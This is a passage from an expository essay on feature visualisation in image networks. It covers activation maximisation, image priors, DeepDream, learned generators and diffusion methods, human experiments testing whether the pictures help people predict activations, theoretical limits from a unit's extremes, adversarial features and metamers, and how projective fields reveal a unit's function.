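Simple arithmetic suggests how this is possible. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a unit has a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 on each of them, in no particular order. Changing every number by 0.02 in the direction of its weight raises the unit's weighted sum by about 30, although a person would barely see the difference. The same sensitivity makes possible adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The network's structure also contributes. Many image networks skip pixels or keep only one value from each small block, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Olah and colleagues considered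 this an important part of the explanation but didn't claim to have a full one.

The simplest remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. For the stroke detector, take

R = (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)²

The weighted sum equals 2(x₂ − x₁) + 2(x₂ − x₃), so if the middle pixel is brighter than a neighbour by d, that difference contributes 2d − λd² once the penalty is subtracted. This is greatest at d = 1/λ, so the middle pixel ends up brighter than its neighbours by 1 when λ = 1, but by only 0.25 when λ = 4. Neither the unit nor the penalty depends on the average brightness, so it stays at its random starting value. If the starting noise averages 0.5, the result for λ = 4 is (0.42, 0.67, 0.42). The stroke's position in this picture comes from the unit, but its contrast is scaled by λ and the grey background comes from the random start.

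Smoothness penalties also remove real edges, which are sharp differences too. Another approach is to shift, rotate or resize the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive the disturbance can build up. A unit with weights 1, −1, 1 and −1 gives a total of 2 on the stripes (1, 0, 1, 0). Move the stripes along by one pixel and the total is −2, so on average they gain nothing. Broader shapes lose much less from such a small shift. (If the unit really did detect one-pixel stripes in an exact position, this would erase them from its picture.)

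A subtler change is to optimise the waves that make up an image instead of its pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations of brightness to rapid alternation between adjacent pixels, and a Fourier transform finds the strength and position of each one. Researchers scale the waves so that the same size of adjustment changes the broad ones more. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, 10u + v and 10u − v, so that u controls their shared brightness and v the difference between them, and a unit has weights 3 and 1. Optimising the pixels directly changes them in the ratio 3 to 1 at the first step. Optimising u and v for the same unit and objective gives slopes of 40 and 2, so the first step changes the pixels in the ratio 402 to 398, an almost even brightening.

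Changing coordinates can affect which of the best images the search reaches, though the best images themselves stay the same. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the change only sped up the search or also acted as a regulariser. They combined Fourier coordinates with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5 per cent, over 2,560 steps. Most later work starts from something close to this recipe. For example, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used Fourier coordinates and random transformations on four image classifiers.

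### DeepDream and learned generators

The method became widely known two years before that recipe, through images that had little to do with single units. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) reported that searching from noise for an image the network would classify as "banana" worked poorly until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. They then started from a photograph instead of noise and changed it to strengthen whatever a chosen layer already responded to, a technique that became known as DeepDream.

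DeepDream's objective adds up the squares of all the activations in a layer. The slope of a² is 2a, so a unit with an activation of 3 gets thirty times as much weight in the change to the image as one with an activation of 0.1. If part of a cloud slightly activates units that respond to birds, the first step makes the cloud more birdlike, which activates those units more. After enough steps, a detailed bird appears in the sky. Mordvintsev and colleagues used a network trained mostly on pictures of animals, which produced animals, while a network trained on places produced buildings.

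Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, made much more realistic pictures, which looked almost like photographs. They used a generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. It had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations of CaffeNet, an image classifier. The search changes only the code, so it can reach only images that the generator can draw. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the settings by a random search for the best-looking pictures, and they found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated its unit and how recognisable it was.

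### How much of the picture comes from the unit?

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the regulariser's contribution in mathematical form. Maximising s(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the single most probable image when probability is proportional to

exp(s(x)) × exp(−λR(x))

The second factor is an image prior, an assumption about which images are likely, which the researcher makes before looking at the unit. According to the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), penalising squared length amounts to assuming that pixel values follow a bell curve around zero. Using no penalty amounts to assuming that all images, including static, are equally likely.

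Some of these assumptions are easy to see in the finished pictures. *SALVE* (2025) penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbours, and applies random transformations. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) penalises pixel values to promote dark backgrounds, so a dark background in one of its pictures is not evidence that the unit responds to darkness.

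Researchers can show how much the prior contributes to a picture by keeping the target the same and changing the prior. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), which reconstructs images from brain recordings, compares three versions of the same reconstructions. One optimises the pixels directly, one fits an untrained generator, and one uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Because the target is the same in each comparison, differences in how plausible the images look come from the prior.

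Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on a feature inside an image network. They kept its activation between about 16 and 18 while using a second network, which scores how well an image fits a caption, to push the pictures increasingly strongly towards a fixed caption. The caption score rose from about 4 to 41, and the content of the pictures changed visibly. Evidently, very different images can produce an activation of about 17. They tested only one feature, so the result doesn't show how much images can typically vary at a fixed activation.

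Some content, however, is very unlikely to have come from the prior. When Mordvintsev and colleagues made pictures of dumbbells, every one included a muscular arm. Their prior required only that the image share simple statistics with photographs, such as correlated neighbouring pixels, and that doesn't produce arms. The arms most likely came from the classifier, which may have been trained only on pictures of dumbbells being lifted.

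This inference is less safe with a learned generator, since one trained on photographs could easily supply an arm itself. In a test described in the 2019 survey, researchers trained a classifier on photographs with the colour channels swapped, then visualised its units with a generator trained on normal photographs. The pictures came out in the swapped colours, so the generator had not simply imposed its own. But Nguyen and colleagues also found that pictures were best for CaffeNet, the network used to train the generator, and worse for networks with less similar designs, though they couldn't rule out greater depth as the cause. A blurred picture from a network unlike CaffeNet may therefore reflect a poor match with the generator rather than a unit without a clear feature.

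This makes it hard to compare networks by their pictures. Zhu and Cangelosi found repeated small motifs in MobileNet, a compact classifier, and diffuse patterns without clear boundaries in a vision transformer. They attributed the contrast to how the two designs process images. They may be right, but the survey notes that different designs often need different optimisation settings to give their best pictures, so some of the contrast could come from the settings.

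### Using real images instead

Dataset examples are the real images that activate a unit most. Because they aren't generated, they can't contain the static that optimisation can produce. A large dataset can also supply images that activate the unit weakly or moderately, which activation maximisation normally doesn't show.

But dataset examples, like the averaged digits, are only correlational evidence. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a picture of a lawn mower on grass activates a unit, it is unclear whether the grass matters. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation is better here because it adds only what raises the activation.

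A two-pixel case supports this argument but also limits it. Suppose the two pixels are always equally bright in the dataset, and a unit has weights 1 and 0, so that only the first pixel affects it. The top dataset examples show both pixels lit. Optimisation with no regulariser lights the first and leaves the second at its random starting value, which correctly suggests that the second doesn't matter. With a smoothness penalty, the best image again has both pixels lit, because the penalty lowers the score of any image in which they differ. The regulariser restores the correlation that optimisation was meant to remove. Learned generators can do the same on a larger scale, because they have learned which objects tend to appear together.

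Optimisation can still reveal a correlation worth testing. The 2019 survey reports a search for images that would make a captioning network produce "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search returned branches and trees with no birds. The researchers then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network still described a bird. Real photographs with that caption would normally contain both a bird and a branch, so looking through them would not have separated the effect of one from the other. The edited photograph is stronger evidence than the search results because it doesn't depend on the generator.

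The number of dataset examples kept also matters. Zhou and colleagues show that when strong activations are rare, most images above any threshold are only just above it. A small change to the threshold can then change many of the examples, and with them what the unit appears to detect. If only the strongest examples are kept, a few extreme images stand in for everything else that activates the unit.

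### Current choices of image prior

Fel and colleagues found that the Fourier recipe fails on newer, deeper classifiers. In a vision transformer, the optimised images had far more fine detail than photographs do, however many random transformations the researchers applied. Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave at its average over a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the waves' positions, or phases, because people recognise objects mainly from phase. Fixing the strengths halves the number of values to optimise and removes the need to tune λ. It also gives every picture the same mixture of coarse and fine detail as an average photograph, so MACO can't show exactly what a unit responds to if that is unusually fine texture or a nearly blank image.

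*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises a new image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a chosen set of real reference images. This largely replaces maximising the activation. To compare two sets of activations, VITAL sorts both and matches them by rank. If the new image gives 5, 1 and 3 and the references give 2, 0 and 9, the targets for the new image are 9, 0 and 2. Sorting discards where each activation occurred, so the method doesn't copy any one photograph. Matching the distribution also discourages endless repetition of a pattern, because that would produce too many high values.

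For a hidden unit, VITAL's references are the image patches that activate the unit most, so, like the dataset-example method, it also picks up things that often appear alongside the feature. For example, the references for a unit that detects beaks will contain a lot of grass. Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, which they calculate by tracing the unit's activation back through the network.

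To visualise a class, the method uses random photographs of that class as references, and its basic objective has no term for the class unit's own activation. The resulting pictures are much easier to recognise than those from earlier methods. An independent image model identified the right class for 67 per cent of the pictures from one widely used network, compared with 13 per cent for MACO and 69 per cent for real photographs. The network itself classified 99.9 per cent of them correctly, so they activate the right outputs. But a picture of a dog made this way looks like a dog partly because it was built to resemble photographs of dogs in the network's earlier layers.

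Zhou and colleagues object to the idea that one image should represent a unit at all. They propose describing how the unit's activation would reshape the whole distribution of natural images:

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of an image among natural images, and β sets how strongly the activation counts. For example, three kinds of image might make up 90, 9 and 1 per cent of all photographs and activate a unit at 0, 1 and 3. Weighting by activation changes these shares to about 67, 18 and 15 per cent with β = 1, and to about 16, 12 and 72 per cent with β = 2. Activation maximisation would show only the third kind. A dataset search for activations above 0.5 would return the second kind nine times out of ten.

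This distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from natural images of all distributions with the same average activation. Nobody knows p(x) exactly, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model in its place and adjust each denoising step to raise the activation. They compared this method with MACO and with a method that steers a diffusion model through text prompts, using 100 features of DINOv3, a large image network. Four people rated how clear the shared content of each set of pictures was, on a scale from 1 to 4, with activations at similar levels across the methods. The new method averaged 2.92, MACO 1.92 and the prompt-based method 1.95.

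These ratings measure clarity, and a diffusion model trained on photographs should produce clear images. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can favour plausible pictures and miss evidence that matters to the network but doesn't look natural. Their method is also slower than ordinary optimisation.

### The strongest picture and the clearest one

Researchers' choices affect the picture even without a learned generator. One example involves TRIBE v2, a network from Meta that predicts activity across the human cortex from the internal activations of a video network. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimised still images to raise the network's predicted activity in each of seven brain regions. They avoided learned image priors because a face in the result might then reflect the generator's training. From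 the predicted activity in the target region, they subtracted the average prediction for the rest of the cortex and a small penalty on the strength of the waves. They ran the optimisation five times per region.

For the fusiform face area, which in people responds more to faces than to other objects, all five runs produced facial features such as eyes, noses and jaw outlines. That is fairly good evidence that the network had learned a link between this region and faces. However, the optimised image reported as the main result had a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 predicted for a photograph of a real face. Allowing colour barely changed the activation, to 0.343, but it covered the face with a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture.

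The run with the highest activation did not clearly produce the most face-like image. Bladon and Bent's cleanest face, with a distinct eye, a symmetrical brow, a nose and a mouth, had a lower activation. This observation comes from a handful of runs on one region, without a statistical test, but it agrees with the lack of correlation that Nguyen and colleagues had reported ten years earlier for a very different method.

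Bladon and Bent recommend looking at several runs and choosing a representative picture by eye. They did this themselves, openly replacing one image in their published grid with the clearest face they had produced. A picture chosen this way is easier to understand, but a researcher who already knows that a region responds to faces will tend to choose the picture that looks most like a face.

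## Do the pictures show how a network handles real inputs?

Someone who has understood a unit from its picture should be able to say which of two new photographs will activate it more. Unlike clarity, that ability is easy to score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the difference between two such scores:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

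The second term matters because people often guess right with no explanation at all.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first test of this kind on hidden units. The researchers used GoogLeNet, the photograph classifier that Olah and colleagues had visualised, and pictures made with Olah's method. GoogLeNet applies each hidden unit's weights at many positions in an image, so the researchers averaged over all positions to get the unit's activation.

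On each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Between them were two new photographs, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant had to pick the one that activates the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic reference images and were close to chance with no reference images, so the synthetic images helped. Real photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline, helped more. Participants were right 92 per cent of the time with the photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average.

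A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ordering. Participants who knew the technique did no better than the others. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, they scored 64 per cent with a synthetic image and 73 per cent with a photograph. The first experiment had also compared units that look especially interpretable with units chosen at random and found little difference, which somewhat eases the suspicion that published pictures work only because researchers pick the best ones.

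Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural inputs. I see little wrong with that reply if that is the goal, but the synthetic pictures could still be useful for another purpose.

Olah and colleagues had argued that optimisation, unlike a photograph, isolates what causes a unit's activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a square in the average colour of the pixels underneath. In one copy the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to say which copy activated the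 unit more. Someone who has learned from a feature visualisation that a unit responds to a dog's eye rather than the whole face should do well on this task.

The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers and kept 50 for each kind of reference image. Two of the researchers also did the task as experts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in these experiments. Chance is 50 per cent throughout.

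| Experiment | Synthetic images | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 82 | 92 | close to 50 |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | 72 | 91 | not tested |
| Covered squares, crowd workers | 67 | 67 | 60 |
| Covered squares, experts | 69 | 73 | 62 |

The synthetic images had no advantage on the task that should have suited them best. They raised crowd workers' accuracy by only 7 percentage points, from 60 per cent without references to 67 per cent. A mixture of synthetic images and photographs also gave 67 per cent. Participants without references probably reached 60 per cent because the test photographs contain clues. Someone who knows nothing about the unit can score 63 per cent by always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered.

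People who saw synthetic images also agreed less with one another. Their choices scored 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.33 among people who saw photographs. However, the test is crude, because the squares had a fixed size and, in some pairs, the two activations differed so little that the right answer was hard to find with any reference image.

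### Less extreme photographs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the original task on a much larger scale, with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 crowd workers. Photographs were again better references than feature visualisations for every network. Workers who saw photographs answered about 80 per cent of the questions correctly. Scores were no higher for newer, larger networks than for GoogLeNet.

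The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. The test photographs had previously come from the very ends of a unit's activation range. Now the strongly activating one came from around the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more than almost every other photograph in the collection. Accuracy with synthetic images fell nearly to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply.

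The researchers found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of extreme images that activated the unit for different reasons, which would have made the test unfair. So people had mainly learned to recognise a unit's most extreme inputs, and that knowledge carried over badly even to inputs with slightly lower activations.

The scores from the easier version also need correcting. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated that version with photographs but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. These images give almost no information about what activates the unit, but participants still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer.

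Participants could choose the right photograph by elimination. If the weakly activating references show corn, a test photograph of corn is probably the wrong answer, whatever the unit responds to. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80, but the order reverses when each score is compared with its own baseline. Borowski's control doesn't account for elimination, because its participants saw no weakly activating images.

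### Do newer pictures help more?

Newer methods produce clearer pictures, but most tests of them have not measured prediction. Görgün and colleagues showed 58 people pictures made by VITAL and by older methods. The participants rated how well a picture fitted a given word, rated how well it fitted the image patches that most activate a hidden unit, and described other pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The descriptions are the most informative result, because nobody had told the participants what they were supposed to see. The ratings against image patches are weaker evidence, because VITAL builds its picture of a hidden unit to resemble those patches.

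Zhou and colleagues also asked their raters for short descriptions and measured how much the descriptions agreed. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, also served as raters and likewise gave the new method the highest scores. But agreement shows only that the images in a set visibly have something in common. Raters might agree, for example, on a background that the generator added to every image.

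Colin and colleagues designed two tests that leave less room for elimination. In one, participants click on the part of a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active. In the other, they describe the feature in words. The features were directions in a layer's activations, which a sparse autoencoder had picked out. (This is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few directions at a time.)

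A heatmap shows how much each part of the photograph matters to the feature, and the click earns a score based on its percentile p on that map. Clicking a spot of average value scores 0.5. For anything above the average, the score is

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m)

where m is the percentile of the average value. If the average lies at the 70th percentile and the click at the 85th, the score is 0.75. The correction stops features that are active over most of a photograph from looking easy to locate.

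The 377 participants whose answers passed the quality checks performed well above chance, with typical scores from 0.71 to 0.86 across six vision transformers. However, they saw a synthetic picture, nine photographs and nine heatmaps together, so the results don't show whether the synthetic picture helped.

Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a large network trained without labels. But it had the lowest clicking score of the six networks, and people's descriptions of its features agreed least. People's confidence that they understand a feature is evidently a poor guide to whether they do, which is also a reason to be cautious about clarity ratings.

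### The route through the network

People might make poor predictions even from good pictures. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) therefore compared the activations that pictures and photographs produce inside the network, without using human participants. If a visualisation of the "cat" output shows how the network handles cats, it should activate much the same hidden units as photographs of cats.

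The similarity measure was rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. Suppose four units have activations of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for one cat photograph and 9, 4, 2 and 1 for another. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1. If a visualisation produces activations of 0, 1, 9 and 4 in the same units, its correlation with the first photograph is −0.8. Ignoring size makes sense here because visualisations usually produce much larger activations than photographs.

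Even photographs of the same class don't correlate perfectly, and photographs of different classes have some similarity. Geirhos and colleagues therefore put each layer's result on a scale between these two baselines:

similarity = (r_picture − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

If two cat photographs correlate at 0.50, a cat and an aeroplane at 0.30, and a cat and the "cat" visualisation at 0.32, the similarity is 0.1. A similarity of 1 would mean the visualisation resembles a cat photograph as much as another cat photograph does.

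The researchers applied this to Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), using ten visualisations for each of ten randomly chosen classes. The similarity was close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations for a "cat" visualisation resembled those for photographs of cats about as little as those for photographs of pizza.

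Visualisations look quite unlike photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would fail this check. They recalculated the baselines with two other collections of photographs, one of which has no classes in common with the network's training images. Photographs within a class still resembled each other much more than visualisations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the result, though the explanation may still be that visualisations differ from the training images much more than any photograph does.

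Layout may partly explain the poor match. The comparison covers every unit at every position in the image, and visualisations often repeat a motif across the whole frame. A picture full of cat ears could contain the right feature and still match a photograph badly, because the photograph has ears in one place and background elsewhere.

When Görgün and colleagues fed visualisations of ResNet-50's output classes back into the network, it assigned only 21 per cent of those made with the Fourier recipe to the intended class, and 29 per cent of those made with MACO. This can happen because the search raises one class score without holding the others down. A picture made for "cat" might score 30 for "cat" but 35 for "tiger", so the network would classify it as a tiger.

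A method could pass the check without being trustworthy. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass in a dataset where all cows stand on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would pass, although the cow is irrelevant to the unit. VITAL would probably do well for a similar reason, since it is designed to make a picture's activations resemble those of real images. The published check also covers only one network, one visualisation method and the output layer, where each unit's correct feature is known in advance.

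### What the extremes leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also considered whether a better search could solve the problem. They assumed a perfect search, which finds the images that activate a unit most and least, along with their activations. They then asked whether a person could use these results to work out how the unit responds to any other image.

If we guess that a unit's activation on an input is the midpoint between its lowest and highest activations, we can't be wrong by more than half the range. A theorem shows that for neural networks in general, no prediction method can guarantee a smaller error. For any method and any unit, there is another unit with the same two extremes for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

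A single pixel is enough to see why. Let its brightness x run from 0 to 1, and take two small networks:

A(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

B(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x)

Both give 0 for black and 1 for white, so both have the same extremes. For mid-grey, A gives 0 and B gives 1. Anyone who knows only the extremes must make the same prediction for both networks, and whatever number they choose will be at least 0.5 away from one of the answers. Each network needs only one ReLU unit, so the example is not exotic. (A also gives 0 for every shade darker than mid-grey, so black is not its only minimum. Tilting the flat part slightly would fix that and hardly change the gap.)

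Knowing more about the type of function helps surprisingly little. A convex function never rises above the straight line between any two points on its graph. Knowing that the function is convex rules out B but still allows the straight line C(x) = x, which has the same extremes as A. The guaranteed error for convex functions is smaller, a quarter of the range. But at a brightness of 0.7, A gives 0.4 and C gives 0.7, so a person can't tell whether the activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

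Linear functions of several inputs can have the same problem. Take two pixels and two linear units:

G = 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1

H = 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9

G and H both reach their minimum of 0 when only the second pixel is white, and their maximum of 1 when only the first is. If both pixels are white, G gives 0.9 and H gives 0.1. The extremes determine the whole function only in very simple cases, such as a linear function of one input, where two points fix the line.

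### How far the theorem reaches

The result for linear units depends on keeping pixels between 0 and 1. Geirhos and colleagues note that without this limit, or with a regulariser, the picture of a linear unit can reveal its weights. If the search instead fixes the image's length, the pictures for G and H are proportional to (0.9, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.9), which are easy to tell apart.

More importantly, the theorem only rules out guarantees. It shows that misleading cases exist in each class of functions, and it measures error on the worst input, which could be an image nobody would show the network. It does not establish how often ordinary training produces a unit whose picture misleads people about ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues treat that as an open problem, though they point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for training to find.

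This is why the theorem doesn't conflict with the 82 per cent in Borowski's first experiment. Participants there chose between two photographs from opposite ends of a unit's range, and their assumptions about the units happened to be mostly right. The theorem implies that the same assumptions would have been wrong for other units with the same extremes, and that nobody can tell from the extremes alone which kind of unit they are looking at.

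Users usually have more than the two extremes, including several pictures, some dataset examples and knowledge of what photographs tend to contain. Geirhos and colleagues argue that extra examples don't restore the guarantee, because two simple functions can share their ten highest peaks and still differ near those peaks. In practice, though, a person who has seen nine dog heads activate a unit will expect a tenth to activate it too, and will often be right. That prediction rests partly on the assumption that similar-looking images have similar effects, which the pictures can't confirm.

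The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand. For 84 units in Inception-V1, Geirhos and colleagues measured how sharply the search changed direction in its first steps, as a rough sign of how far each unit was from linear. People did somewhat better on units where the direction changed less (a rank correlation of −0.36). A second measure of linearity showed no relationship, so the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

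### Forming a hypothesis and testing it

On their conference poster, Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploration and for generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They also showed that someone who controls a network can change its pictures while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary images. This gives an outside auditor particular reason not to treat a picture as proof.

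*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automated one way of testing a hypothesis about what a neuron responds to. The method collects the photographs that most activate a neuron, groups similar ones and proposes a verbal label for each group. An image generator then makes new pictures from the label alone, and the method checks how often they strongly activate the neuron. For one neuron in the classifier ResNet-18, the method proposed the labels "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Pictures made from the first label had an activation rate of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for the second.

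Both labels had looked reasonable, so without the test the error would probably have gone unnoticed. Across neurons in ResNet-50, labels from this method had an average activation rate of 86 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the best earlier method. Some of that gap exists because the method discards labels that fail the same kind of test. A high rate also doesn't show that a label is specific enough. A neuron that responds to any fur would pass as a detector of curly coats unless someone also tested it on smooth ones.

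### Patterns that people can't see

All these tests assume that a unit's feature is something a person could recognise in a good enough picture. Borowski and colleagues suggested that a network might instead be sensitive to patterns that people can't perceive.

Such patterns can be highly informative in principle. Suppose that in photographs of cats, each of the 150,528 numbers in the image is higher or lower by 0.001, in a fixed arrangement, and otherwise varies at random by about 0.1. Nobody could see this. But a unit with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 on each number, matching the arrangement, adds up all the tiny shifts to about 1.5, while the random variation mostly cancels and comes to about 0.4. The unit would detect cats very reliably. (Neighbouring pixels in real photographs vary together, so the cancellation would be less complete.)

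In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that real datasets contain patterns like this. They altered each training image slightly until an existing network assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. A person would see mislabelled photographs, such as a dog marked "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it was right about 63 per cent of the time.

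The new labels were random, so the visible content of the training images could not help the network learn them. It must have learned from the slight alterations, which must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of each class. A network fooled by an adversarial example is therefore not always responding to meaningless noise. The static in an unregularised visualisation may sometimes show part of what the network uses, and removing it with a regulariser would then make the picture clearer but less complete.

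In 2023, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues studied the metamers of neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Metamers are inputs that differ physically but have the same effect on an observer, such as two mixtures of light that look the same yellow. For a unit that computes x₁ − x₂, the pixel pairs (0.9, 0.4) and (0.5, 0) are metamers, because both give 0.5.

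To make metamers for a whole layer, the researchers started from noise and adjusted it until the layer's activations matched those for a real photograph. The network classified both images the same way. People could usually recognise the object when the match was in an early layer, but for late layers in most networks they could not, and many of those images looked like noise or meaningless texture. Other networks often failed to recognise the late-layer images too, which suggests that networks vary in which differences they ignore.

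Metamers show that a visualisation method could produce many different images that a late layer responds to in much the same way. Some look like a dog and others look like nothing recognisable. A natural-image prior tends to select the first kind, so a viewer cannot tell from the resulting picture that the second kind exists.

Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it, made metamers easier for people to recognise. Similarly, in the large experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, synthetic images helped people substantially more with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with the ordinary version, although photographs helped more than synthetic images for both. Training that discourages reliance on tiny changes to an image seems to bring a network's features closer to what people can see.

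In 2026, Colin and colleagues reported that people found the features of four large general-purpose networks harder to interpret than those of an ordinary classifier of the same size. They suggest that such networks may develop "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to a person. However, they found no significant link between performance on visual tasks and interpretability across the six networks in the study, so their data give this idea only limited support.

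People did better with networks whose features were active in small, well-defined regions, and with networks that grouped objects into broad categories much as people do. Agreement with people about fine visual detail made no clear difference. The earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people understood it, but it compared single units and used the task that lets people answer by elimination. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored 0.80 on the clicking test, compared with 0.71 for its predecessor, DINOv2. This suggests that training can make features easier to interpret, but six networks are too few to separate the effect of local features from that of other differences between the networks.

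## Does a single neuron stand for a single thing?

Weight pictures, feature visualisations and dataset examples show what excites a unit, but not what the rest of the network does with its activation. Units with identical incoming weights can do different jobs. For example, the three-pixel stroke detector has an activation of 2.0 on a thin horizontal stroke. In a digit classifier, it might have an outgoing weight of 1.5 to the "7" output, so the stroke adds 3.0 to the score for 7. In a network that estimates the thickness of a pen, the same unit might have an outgoing weight of −0.5, so the stroke lowers the estimate by 1.0. The unit's activation indicates the top bar of a 7 in the classifier and a fine nib in the pen network, even though its weight picture is the same in both.

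### A network trained on shaded surfaces

Neuroscientists faced this problem first. In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel reported that single cells in a cat's visual cortex respond better to bars and edges at particular angles than to spots of light. Researchers then generally assumed that these cells detect the boundaries of objects. Lehky and Sejnowski trained a small network whose units looked much like these cells (*Network model of shape-from-shading*, 1988), although its task had nothing to do with boundaries.

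The network's task was to work out the curvature of a surface from its shading. At any point, a smooth surface bends most along one direction and least along the direction at right angles to it. These two amounts of bending are called the principal curvatures. The network had to report both curvatures and their orientation for each of 2,000 images of matte curved surfaces, which differed in shape, position and lighting. None of the images contained a sharp boundary, so shading was the only cue.

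*Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (Sejnowski and Lehky, 1987) describes the network's 122 input units, which imitated cells in the retina that compare the light at one spot with the light around it. These inputs fed 27 hidden units, which fed 24 output units arranged in four rows and six columns. Each column stood for an orientation. Two rows stood for the smaller curvature and two for the larger, with one row in each pair for convex surfaces and one for concave. After about 40,000 training presentations with back-propagation, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values.

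The incoming weights of most hidden units then formed oriented patterns like those of cells in the visual cortex. Drawn as pictures, they were much closer to the edge detectors Sanderson had hoped for than anything in the digit classifier. The output units looked like bar detectors too. Each responded most strongly to bars of light at a certain angle, and its response also depended on the bar's length. An experimenter who didn't know how the network had been trained would probably have concluded that it analysed outlines.

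The outgoing weights suggested a different interpretation. Some hidden units had weights that varied from column to column but little from row to row, so they mainly signalled the orientation of the curvature. Others had weights that varied by row, and these units separated convex surfaces from concave ones. A few units with circular patterns distinguished the larger curvature from the smaller. The same three types appeared in many training runs from different random starts. Sejnowski and Lehky concluded that a hidden unit's function was "only revealed when its outputs were examined". They named the pattern of outgoing connections the projective field, by analogy with the receptive field, which is the pattern of inputs that drives a cell.

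This leaves open whether cells in the visual cortex compute curvature, but it shows that their response to edges can't settle the question. The account is incomplete even for the model, because some hidden units had irregular patterns and combinations of units may have carried information that no single unit did.

The outgoing weights were also unusually easy to interpret, because the researchers had decided in advance what every output meant. In a deeper network, most outgoing weights lead to other hidden units whose meaning nobody knows, so they are hard to interpret for the same reason as the incoming weights of a second-layer unit.

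### Units and directions

Individual units also may not be the right things to interpret. A layer with 16 units produces a list of 16 activations, h, which is a point in a space with one axis per unit. The images that most excite one unit are those whose points lie furthest along its axis. But a researcher could equally choose any other direction v in that space and look for the images with the highest score h·v.

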